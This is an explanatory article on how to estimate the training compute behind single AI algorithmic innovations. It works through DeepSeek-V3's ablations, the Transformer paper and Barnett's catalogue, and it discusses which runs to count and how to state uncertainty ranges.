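# Estimating the compute used to develop a single AI innovation

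## What is being estimated and who needs it

An algorithmic innovation in AI is a change in how developers build a model, such as a new network architecture, a better way of choosing training text, or a method that uses chips more fully during training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combine dozens of these innovations. Developers mostly test a change by training models with and without it, and each training run uses computing power, or compute. The compute used to develop one innovation is the total for these runs. Companies rarely publish that total, so outsiders estimate it from research papers, technical reports and, in a few cases, development logs.

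### Runs, operations and hardware

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model short pieces of text called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. A run is one training of one model with one fixed configuration. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition in its study of Moshi, a speech model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai. Kyutai logged 3,534 runs for Moshi's most novel parts alone.

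Compute can mean either total compute or hardware capacity. Total compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Hardware capacity is the number of operations the available chips can perform per second, measured in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has a capacity of about 1,000 TFLOP/s. A thousand H100s running for one hour perform as many operations as one H100 running for a thousand hours, but they have a thousand times the capacity.

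Developers often report compute in a third unit, the GPU hour, which is one graphics processing unit (GPU) running for one hour. Eight GPUs running for ten hours make 80 GPU hours. To convert GPU hours to FLOP, you need to know how fast the chip can run and how much of that speed the run used.

### From a small test to the final run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes in detail the usual routine for testing a change. The team starts from a design that already works. It trains a baseline model on that design and a second model that differs in only one component, because a team that changes two things at once cannot tell which one made the difference. This comparison is called an ablation, and the run that includes the innovation is the treated run.

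These tests have to use little compute. Hugging Face's standard ablation model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight H100s, or roughly 300 GPU hours. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU hours, about a thousand times as many. Some tests trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, compared with 11 trillion in the main run. For very large models, even a shortened run at full size takes too much compute. The developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, ran some of their ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model.

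In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also found that many innovations look good in small models and disappoint in large ones, according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Teams therefore test promising ideas on models much larger than those in the first trial, a step called validation at scale, before using them in the final run, which produces the released model. If a change passes, the team usually adds it to the baseline and tests the next idea on the updated baseline.

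### What DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours leave out

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the full training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training, the long main stage in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which shapes how it answers users, took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total was $5.576 million, which many commentators took to be the cost of developing the model.

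DeepSeek had not made that claim, and the next sentence of its report excludes the costs of "prior research and ablation experiments" on architectures, algorithms and data. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article published in the Interconnects newsletter soon after the release, called it deceptive to price a model by its final run and guessed that the pre-training experiments had taken two to four times the reported compute. Its author's team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training recipe for the Tülu 3 model family, and DeepSeek's way of counting would include only one of those runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs made up less than half of that spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies.

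DeepSeek's report describes some of the work that the 2.788 million hours exclude. For example, DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction, a training objective in which the model learns to predict an additional token beyond the next one, at two sizes. It trained a baseline with 15.7 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and another with 228.7 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens, then trained a matching model with multi-token prediction for each. On HumanEval, a programming test, multi-token prediction raised the score from 20.7 to 26.8 at the small size and from 44.5 to 53.7 at the large size. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it raised the score by 3.3 points at the small size but lowered it by 0.9 at the large size. The larger pair took a lot of compute, but DeepSeek would not have seen that reversal without it.

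Even if we knew the total compute used in the research for DeepSeek-V3, we would not know how much went into multi-token prediction or any other single innovation. The model also uses a memory-saving form of attention and a way of sending each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek had already tested both in its previous model. Other techniques came from outside the company. The compute used to develop everything in DeepSeek-V3 is therefore spread across several years, several organisations and many papers.

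### Who wants a figure for each innovation

One group wants this estimate to judge compute caps, which are proposed legal limits on the operations or hardware a developer may use. A cap might limit a developer to 10²¹ FLOP a month, or to 5,000 TFLOP/s of hardware, which is five H100s. The aim is to keep developers from training dangerous models, but better algorithms weaken any cap by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A cap would stay effective longer if it also slowed the research that produces better algorithms. Whether it would slow that research depends on how much compute an innovation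 takes.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier models they build on. Barnett chose these two because they were the most capable open models at their release and their developers documented them well. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including ablations. The catalogue also lists the hardware capacity used for the experiments where the papers disclose it. The estimate for the Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind nearly all language models, is 4.00 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine of about 85 TFLOP/s. The largest estimate, for the 2024 paper that proposed multi-token prediction for large models, is 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, almost ten thousand times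 as much. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Economists who study AI research want the same kind of figure for another purpose. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat research as a production process that turns human labour, AI capabilities and compute for experiments into more efficient algorithms. If experiments are indispensable, a shortage of compute holds research back however clever the human or AI researchers are. Cunningham and colleagues list each input's share of research spending among the biggest unknowns.

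Existing estimates of how easily research compute and labour can replace each other depend heavily on how one counts compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports this as an elasticity of substitution, where values above 1 mean fairly easy replacement and values near zero mean almost none. The estimate is 2.58 when compute is measured as a raw quantity. When it is measured as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of the largest current models, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Which estimate is more relevant depends largely on whether innovations need tests near that size. Records of how much compute individual innovations took, and at what model sizes, are direct evidence on this question.

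Estimates of the compute used to develop innovations also help researchers study how much progress research compute produces. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the adoption of the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data. Major innovations like these can take very different amounts of compute to develop. In Barnett's catalogue, the Chinchilla experiments used 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as those in the Transformer paper.

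The return on research compute is harder to state than that comparison suggests, because an innovation's gain grows with the size of the model that uses it. According to the Epoch AI essay, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 88% figure is extrapolated from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of about 10²³ FLOP.

Environmental researchers want to know how much electricity development uses. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that most developers who disclose emissions report only those of the final run, although development took 82.2% of the GPU hours for Olmo 3, the open model family they examined. A total for development shows how much energy the research consumed, and a breakdown by innovation or component would show which research choices consumed it. López-Rauhut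 and colleagues come close to such a breakdown by dividing Moshi's compute among its parts. In these energy estimates, a failed run counts as much as a successful one of the same length, since both drew power.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

These groups all want to know how much compute an innovation took, but they do not all need the same number. Compute used is the amount that went into developing the innovation. Compute required is the minimum needed to find and confirm it. A third quantity is the compute the developers would have saved by never trying it.

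An invented example shows how far apart the three can be. Let one unit be 10²⁰ FLOP. A team tests a new kind of network layer by training a small baseline model and four small models with the new layer, using 1 unit for each. The four models use different settings, and only the fourth beats the baseline. The team then trains a large baseline and a large model with the new layer, using 20 units for each, and the advantage holds. In the same month, the team tests a second, unrelated idea against the same two baselines.

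| Runs | Compute used | Compute required | Saved if never tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four small treated runs | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Large baseline | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Large treated run | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 24 |

The team used 45 units. It would have needed only 12 if it had found the right setting on the first try and stopped both large runs a quarter of the way through, when the difference was already clear. If the team had never had the idea, it would have saved 24 units, because it would still have had to run both baselines for the second idea.

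A regulator who wants to know whether the layer could have been developed under a cap of 20 units needs compute required. It could have been, although the team used more than 40 units. An auditor who adds up the team's electricity needs compute used. A research manager who wants to know how much compute dropping the idea would free up needs the 24-unit figure.

Environmental accounting ran into the same difficulty decades ago. Life cycle assessment adds up a product's emissions and resource use from raw material to waste, and from early on, assessments contradicted one another. In the 1990s, practitioners tried to settle these disputes by separating two questions (Ekvall, 2020, *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*). An attributional study estimates what share of the world's environmental burdens belongs to a product, while a consequential study estimates how making and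 using the product changes those burdens.

Ekvall's example is a Swedish plant that produces both heat for homes and electricity. An attributional study of the heat uses some rule to divide the plant's emissions between heat and electricity, and counts only the heat's share. A consequential study counts the plant's emissions and subtracts the emissions avoided at other power stations, which can now run less.

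Compute used is an attributional quantity. The shared baselines, like the power plant, have to be divided by a rule that someone chooses. If each of the two ideas bears half, the layer's share of the compute falls from 45 units to 34.5. The compute that would have been saved if nobody had tried the innovation is a consequential quantity. Guidance from the United Nations Environment Programme, reproduced in *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044*, includes an activity in a consequential study only to the extent that it would change with demand. The baselines in the example would not have changed, so they are left out. Compute required fits neither type, because it describes a leaner project that nobody carried out.

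The consequential figure depends heavily on the assumed alternative. If the team's chips are never idle, dropping the layer lets the next idea in the queue use them, and the company saves no compute. If the layer later lets the developer train a final model of the same quality with 300 fewer units, never trying it would have saved 24 units of research but added 300 units of training. Ekvall considers consequential studies more accurate but says attributional ones have other advantages. One of the criteria is that a method should give roughly the same answer whoever applies it. Compute used does better on this criterion because an analyst can take it from a log once the rule for shared runs is fixed, whereas the saving depends on a guess about what the team would have done instead.

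López-Rauhut and colleagues state that their study of Moshi is attributional and that the compute was for developing and publicly releasing a speech model that responds within 200 milliseconds. Life cycle assessment requires such a statement of purpose. The purpose is harder to define for a single innovation, because it could be having the idea, showing that it works in a small model, or showing that it works at the size of the final model. In the example, the last of these accounts for 40 of the 45 units.

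### What the catalogue's figures bound

Barnett calls the catalogue's figures a lower bound on the compute used but not on the compute required. They are a lower bound on the compute used because a paper presents the experiments that support its argument and usually leaves out preliminary trials, bugs and abandoned variants. If the team in the example published the two baselines, the successful small run and the large treated run, a reader would count only 42 of the 45 units the team used.

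The second half follows because a team may use more compute than it needs. A lower bound on compute required is an amount below which nobody could have found and confirmed the innovation. The 42 units are not a lower bound, since 12 would have been enough. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments and to stop unpromising ones sooner. Teams can reduce hardware capacity even further by running fewer chips for longer. Hugging Face's day and a half of work on eight H100s would take about twelve days on one, provided the model fits in that chip's memory.

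The compute required can also be higher than the published figure. The 12-unit figure applies to a team that knew the right setting in advance. A team that had to try all four settings would have needed 15 units. If it had also tried forty other ideas first, at one unit each, it would have needed 55, which is more than the 42 in the paper, though how much of that search should count toward the one idea that worked is debatable. The compute required always depends on what a team already knows. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what worked at a leading company could replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost.

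Barnett argues that comparing published compute figures with a cap on compute overstates the cap's effect, because researchers would economise under a cap. But the published figures omit unpublished failures and later validation at scale, both of which Barnett lists as limitations, and these omissions make the comparison understate the cap's effect. One cannot tell from the published figures which bias is larger.

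The claim about compute used holds if every run in a paper counts in full towards the innovation, as in Barnett's sums, but it can fail otherwise. In the invented example, the baselines also served a second idea. Splitting their compute evenly between the two ideas leaves the layer with 34.5 units, so the published total of 42 is too high, even though it omits three of the team's runs.

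## Calculating the compute of published runs

Few papers state how many operations their experiments took. Most give either the size of each model and the amount of training text, or the type of chip and how long the chips ran. Compute can be estimated from either pair of facts, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models, covers both methods.

### Counting operations

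Training takes each token through two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The chip multiplies the numbers entering each layer by the layer's parameters and adds up the products, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to change the parameters. It calculates how the prediction error depends on each layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's input, because the layer before needs that result. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, and the two passes together take six:

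compute in FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula leaves out the step that changes the parameters, because that step happens only once for a large batch of tokens. If a team trains on the same text twice, each token in the text counts twice. Hugging Face's standard ablation, with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, comes to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives this derivation and warns about a difference in conventions. Some measuring software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because chips perform them in a single instruction, while chip makers count them as two. An estimate that uses the software's count without doubling it will be half the correct value.

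The formula also leaves out part of attention, which a Transformer uses to relate each token to the others. Comparing tokens takes operations but no parameters, and the number of comparisons grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens. Based on the model's published dimensions, the comparisons at that length add about 14% to the formula's result.

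A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Most of DeepSeek-V3's layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model sends each token through only eight of them, plus a shared expert that every token uses. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. The formula should use the 37 billion, because the other parameters aren't involved in any multiplications for that token. The total still matters for hardware capacity, because the chips have to hold all the experts in memory.

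For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times as much.

### Counting chip time

The second method starts from the hardware:

compute in FLOP = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieved. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large distributed runs at 30–50%, and measured 30–75% for chips working alone on image-processing networks. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the H800, because it has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly.

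When a paper reports enough information to use both methods, one can calculate the utilisation. Hugging Face's ablation took about a day and a half on eight H100s, which could have performed about 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time at full speed. The first method gave 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the utilisation was 26%, which is a little low but believable.

The peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a specification sheet lists separate speeds for 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Some sheets also list a speed, usually twice the ordinary one, that assumes many of the numbers are zero. This higher speed does not apply to normal training.

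The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 depends heavily on the number format. Pre-training took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. Denain and Wu put the chip's peak speed at 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,513 TFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation in 8-bit numbers and states that this theoretically doubles the speed, which would put the 8-bit peak near 1,980 TFLOP/s. The table applies Denain and Wu's utilisation range to each of the three peak speeds.

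| Assumed peak speed | Compute at 15–35% utilisation | Utilisation implied by 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 989 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | 1.4–3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| 1,513 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | 2.2–5.1 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| 1,980 TFLOP/s (twice the 16-bit speed) | 2.8–6.6 × 10²⁴ | 17% |

The hardware estimates range from 1.4 to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a factor of five, even though the chip hours are known almost exactly. Counting operations avoids both uncertain inputs, and Epoch AI prefers it when enough details are available.

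Chip time is the better starting point when a paper describes the architecture too vaguely, or when a developer publishes a log of GPU hours but not the size of every model. It can also include work that the first formula misses. For instance, DeepSeek saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass.

Where both methods are possible, the second is a useful check on the first. For example, the mistaken figure of 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 would mean the chips ran at three times the highest peak speed in the table. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to verify the compute a developer declares.

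### DeepSeek's multi-token prediction ablation

The first formula is enough for DeepSeek's four multi-token prediction runs. All four runs trained mixture-of-experts models, so the table uses the models' active parameters instead of their totals of 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.92 × 10²² |
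| Small with multi-token prediction | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.92 × 10²² |
| Large baseline | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 6.77 × 10²² |
| Large with multi-token prediction | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 6.77 × 10²² |
| Total | | | 1.74 × 10²³ |

The two large models account for 78% of the total compute, although each was trained on fewer than half as many tokens as each small one. At the rate DeepSeek achieved in the final run, the four runs would have taken about 141,000 GPU hours, or 5% of the hours it reported for the full training. The true number was probably higher, since research runs tend to use chips less fully.

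Barnett's catalogue has a separate entry for DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, also at 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP. The two runs that used multi-token prediction total only 8.7 × 10²² FLOP, so Barnett must have counted both baseline runs in full as well, a choice other analysts might not make.

The match also implies that Barnett left out the extra module that makes the additional prediction. DeepSeek lists parameter counts for the models as they run after training, with the module removed. During training, the module adds one more Transformer layer, a matrix that combines two inputs, and a second pass through the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction. In the full-size DeepSeek-V3, these add about 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 billion parameters' worth of work per token, together 4% of the 37 billion.

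If the module added 4% to the compute of each treated run in the ablation, the total would rise to 1.77 × 10²³. The percentage may be higher in small models, where the output layer makes up more of the model, but even 15% would raise the total only to 1.87 × 10²³. Leaving out the module therefore affects the estimate far less than how the baselines are treated.

### The Transformer paper by both methods

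The catalogue's figure for the Transformer, 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, takes more work to reproduce. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes two main models trained to translate from English to German. The base model had 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps in 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips. The big model had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps in three and a half days on the same chips.

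Each step used a batch of about 25,000 source tokens (the English text) and 25,000 target tokens (the German). In a translation Transformer, the encoder reads the source text and the decoder writes the translation, so each token passes through only about half of the parameters. Each parameter therefore processes roughly 25,000 tokens per step, and entering 50,000 in the formula would double the answer. At 25,000 tokens per step, the total is 2.5 billion tokens for the base model and 7.5 billion for the big one, and the formula gives 9.8 × 10¹⁷ and 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

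Vaswani and colleagues published much higher figures, 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the base model and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the big one. They multiplied the training time by the number of chips and by 9.5 TFLOP/s, their estimate of the speed a P100 can sustain. The catalogue lists 84.8 TFLOP/s for the eight chips, or 10.6 each, so their estimate assumes about 90% utilisation. Epoch AI considers anything above 75% very unlikely even on a single chip. The operation counts imply much more plausible rates of 27% for the base model and 37% for the big one.

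Epoch AI's worked example for the big model adds up the operations layer by layer, which gives only 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The example assumes that each of the 16 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, takes 64 numbers per token as input. In Vaswani and colleagues' design, each head takes all 1,024. Correcting this raises the count to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the simple formula's result.

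Epoch AI checked its layer sizes by adding up the parameters, but the sum matched the published 213 million only because a second mistake offset the error in the layer sizes. The example counts three separate word tables, while the model uses one table for all three purposes.

Vaswani and colleagues also trained 18 variants of the base model to find out which features of the design mattered. They changed the number of attention heads, the number and width of the layers, the settings that prevent overfitting, and the way the model represents word order. The paper's ablation table lists a parameter count for each variant whose count differs from the base model's, from 28 million to 168 million. Across all 18 variants, the counts add up to 1,208 million. Each variant trained for 100,000 steps, so together they took 1.81 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1.7 times the compute of the two main models.

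Vaswani and colleagues also report results for base and big English–French models, which required two more runs. The next table assumes that these two runs took as long as the English–German pair and that every variant took 12 hours. The compute columns are in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

| Runs | GPU hours | Operations counted | Chip time at 30% utilisation | Chip time at 9.5 TFLOP/s |
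|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, English–German | 96 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Big, English–German | 672 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 23.0 |
| 18 variants of the base model | 1,728 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 59.1 |
| Base and big, English–French | 768 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 26.3 |
| Total | 3,264 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 111.6 |

Counting operations gives 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all 22 runs, within 2% of the catalogue's figure. Chip time gives 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 5.0 × 10¹⁹ at 40%. Using the chip speed that Vaswani and colleagues assumed gives nearly three times the catalogue's figure.

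Matching the catalogue is weaker evidence here than it is for DeepSeek. The catalogue gives only the paper's total, to two or three digits, and the 20 English–German runs at 42% utilisation would also come to 4.0 × 10¹⁹ without any French runs. In DeepSeek's ablation, the parameter and token counts are exact enough that few other calculations would match the catalogue.

### Common errors and their size

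Some errors change an estimate by a few percent and others by a factor of ten. The table shows the size of each error, using the cases above and invented examples for seeds, evaluation and synthetic data.

| Error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Using total instead of active parameters | 10 times too high for DeepSeek's ablation |
| Using the peak speed of the wrong number format | Wrong by up to 2 times on an H800 |
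| Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation | Half the true figure |
| Counting source and target tokens separately | 2 times too high for the Transformer |
| Leaving out the ablation table | 46% too low for the Transformer |
| Counting an average over five seeds as one run | One-fifth of the true figure |
| Leaving out evaluation | Usually well under 5% too low |
| Leaving out synthetic data | As little as one-sixth of the true figure |

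Mistakenly using total parameters for DeepSeek's ablation gives 1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The leading digits are almost the same as those of the correct answer, so an analyst comparing the result with the catalogue could take the difference for a typo in the exponent.

Assuming the wrong number format causes larger errors in compute estimates for some older chips than for the H800. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100 chip. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix multiplication, and the compute estimate could differ by a factor of four depending on these details.

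A seed is the starting value for a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the training text. Researchers repeat a run with different seeds to measure how much of a difference in scores is due to chance. They often report only the average, so a single row in a results table can represent five runs. The number of seeds is usually in a caption or an appendix.

Tuning sweeps are harder to count. In a sweep, a team trains the same model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Vaswani and colleagues mention "only a small number of experiments" to choose settings for a further task, parsing English sentences into their grammatical structure. Their footnote on individual contributions credits one of them with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". Neither phrase gives the number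 of runs, which is needed to calculate the total compute.

Evaluation needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter per token instead of the six needed for training. Testing a model on 100 million tokens after every billion tokens of training adds about 3% to the run's compute, while testing it once at the end adds almost nothing.

Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can take more compute than training on it. Writing a token also takes about two operations per active parameter, but the model writing the text is often much larger than the one being trained. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, had written all the text for one of the runs with 2.4 billion active parameters, the writing would have taken about five times as many operations as the training.

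The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so how to count training compute is now a legal question. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include the compute used to generate synthetic data. A paper that introduces an innovation rarely reports how much compute was used to generate text borrowed from another project, so analysts usually leave that compute out.

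### Stating a range

The European Commission's (2025) AI Act guidelines include an annex that describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to estimating training compute. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers may use either if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Developers who know their own token counts can meet that standard, but outsiders who have to guess the utilisation often can't, since the highest value in Denain and Wu's range is 2.3 times the lowest.

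Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by how much it had to assume. If a paper gives all the details, or the only guess is an ordinary one about utilisation, Epoch AI labels the estimate "confident" and expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of it with 90% probability. Further gaps widen the range to a factor of 10. If the training time and hardware are guesses, the range widens to a factor of 31.

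For a particular paper, varying only the missing fact is more informative. Suppose Vaswani and colleagues had reported their GPU hours but not the type of chip. Epoch AI recommends assuming the average speed of the chips used in that year's papers, which for 2017 was 5.8 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 18.7 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. With 3,264 GPU hours and 30% utilisation, the estimate would range from 2.1 to 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The count of 3.9 × 10¹⁹ falls inside that range but is not close to either end. Epoch AI also advises assuming 32-bit numbers for work before 2019, which here would have given the low end, about half the true amount.

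When a paper doesn't report token counts, an analyst can estimate them from similar runs. For their parsing experiments, Vaswani and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer on two sets of sentences but didn't report the number of steps. They kept most settings from the base model, so 100,000 steps with the same batch size is a reasonable guess. A model of this kind has roughly 100 million parameters, so each run would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The two runs would raise the paper's total from 3.9 × 10¹⁹ to 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the "small number" of tuning experiments amounted to zero to ten more full runs, the total would be between 4.2 × 10¹⁹ and 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An analyst who publishes that range should also publish the guess of ten, so that someone with better information can replace it.

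Denain and Wu use a Monte Carlo simulation to combine uncertain inputs. It draws a random value for each input from a range of plausible ones, calculates the result, and repeats this 50,000 times. The published range is the middle 90% of the results. Multiplying all the low values together and then all the high values would give too wide a range, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

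For an innovation with many runs, the width of that range depends on whether the errors are shared. Take 20 runs of equal size, each uncertain by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total is uncertain by only about 30%. If all 20 estimates depend on the same guess about utilisation, the total is still uncertain by a factor of 3. Runs in one paper usually share chips, software and number format, so their errors are mostly shared. Denain and Wu make a similar assumption across whole companies. In each round of the simulation, they draw one utilisation for pre-training and apply it to every model.

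## Deciding which runs belong to the innovation

An analyst can usually estimate the compute of a well-documented run to within a factor of 3. The choice of which runs to count can change the total far more. For example, the catalogue's estimate for auxiliary-loss-free load balancing grows 67-fold if the analyst includes a single later experiment by the company that developed the method.

### One method, two totals

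The method solves a problem in mixture-of-experts models. For every token, such a model scores its experts and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. Some experts can end up with far more tokens than others. The experts that receive few tokens then learn little, and the chips holding the overloaded experts delay the rest. Developers usually prevent this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the prediction error during training. A large penalty makes the model worse because training gives up some predictive accuracy to spread tokens more evenly.

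DeepSeek replaced the penalty with a bias for each expert, a number the training software adds to that expert's score when the model chooses experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount and raises the bias of underloaded ones. The bias affects only the choice of experts, and the original score still determines how much each chosen expert contributes to the output.

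The paper that introduced the method appeared in August 2024, and Barnett estimates that its experiments used 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP. Four months later, the DeepSeek-V3 report described a much larger test with two pairs of models. In each pair, one model used the penalty and the other used the new method.

| Pair | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute per run (FLOP) | Compute per pair (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
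| Small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.92 × 10²² | 3.83 × 10²² |
| Large | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 7.25 × 10²² | 1.45 × 10²³ |
| Total | | | | 1.83 × 10²³ |

The new method predicted unseen text slightly better at both sizes and improved most of the test scores. In the large pair, the HumanEval score rose from 40.2 to 46.3, while the MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

Adding the compute for DeepSeek's load-balancing test to that of the originating paper gives 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP, 67 times the catalogue's figure. Barnett left this test out but gave a separate row to DeepSeek's test of multi-token prediction, which comes from the same report and took almost as much compute. An analyst who treated the two methods alike would either add 1.83 × 10²³ FLOP for load balancing or drop 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP for multi-token prediction. The choice matters much less for multi-token prediction, because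 the paper that proposed it for large models used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, and including DeepSeek's test raises the total by a factor of only 1.45.

The figure of 2.76 × 10²¹ for load balancing may be wrong. Barnett lists exactly the same number for an unrelated 2019 method that removes duplicate lines from training text, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, counting the later test would still multiply it by nearly eight.

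DeepSeek also trained six smaller models to find out why the method helps. The usual penalty evens out the load within each text, while the new method does so only across a whole batch of texts. DeepSeek therefore tried a penalty that also works across the batch, and it did as well as the new method. With 1-billion-parameter models, the prediction error was 2.258 for the usual penalty and 2.253 for both the new method and the batch-wide penalty. With 3-billion-parameter models, the corresponding errors were 2.085 and 2.080.

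DeepSeek gives no token counts for these six runs. If each had trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, with the same share of active parameters as the small pair, together they would have used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 8% of the main test's compute. These runs belong to the innovation less clearly than the main test does. They explain the method's advantage, but two of the six tested a rival method.

### First trials and tuning

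There is good reason to count first trials, since the innovation would not exist without them. But they are hard to assign to a particular innovation, because a team running its first trials often does not yet know what it will end up with. López-Rauhut and colleagues describe an experimentation phase at Kyutai, which took 25% of the compute for Moshi, in which the researchers tried alternative architectures before settling on a design. A run from this phase may have influenced several parts of the final model or none, and a list of runs with their settings and durations does not show which parts, if any, it influenced.

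The purpose of a run is a better guide than its outcome. A run belongs to an innovation if the developers did it to learn whether or how that innovation works, even if the version they tried performed worse than the alternatives. All four small runs in the invented example count, because each tested a version of the new layer. A failed test of some other idea does not count, even if the failure led the team towards the layer. Counting such tests could attribute all of a team's earlier experiments to its latest success.

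Tuning runs divide in a similar way. The load-balancing method adds a setting, the amount by which the software changes the bias after each step, and the runs used to choose that amount belong to the method. Learning-rate sweeps usually don't, because every model needs a learning rate and the team would have run them anyway. But if an innovation works only with a new learning rate, the extra sweep to find it belongs to the innovation.

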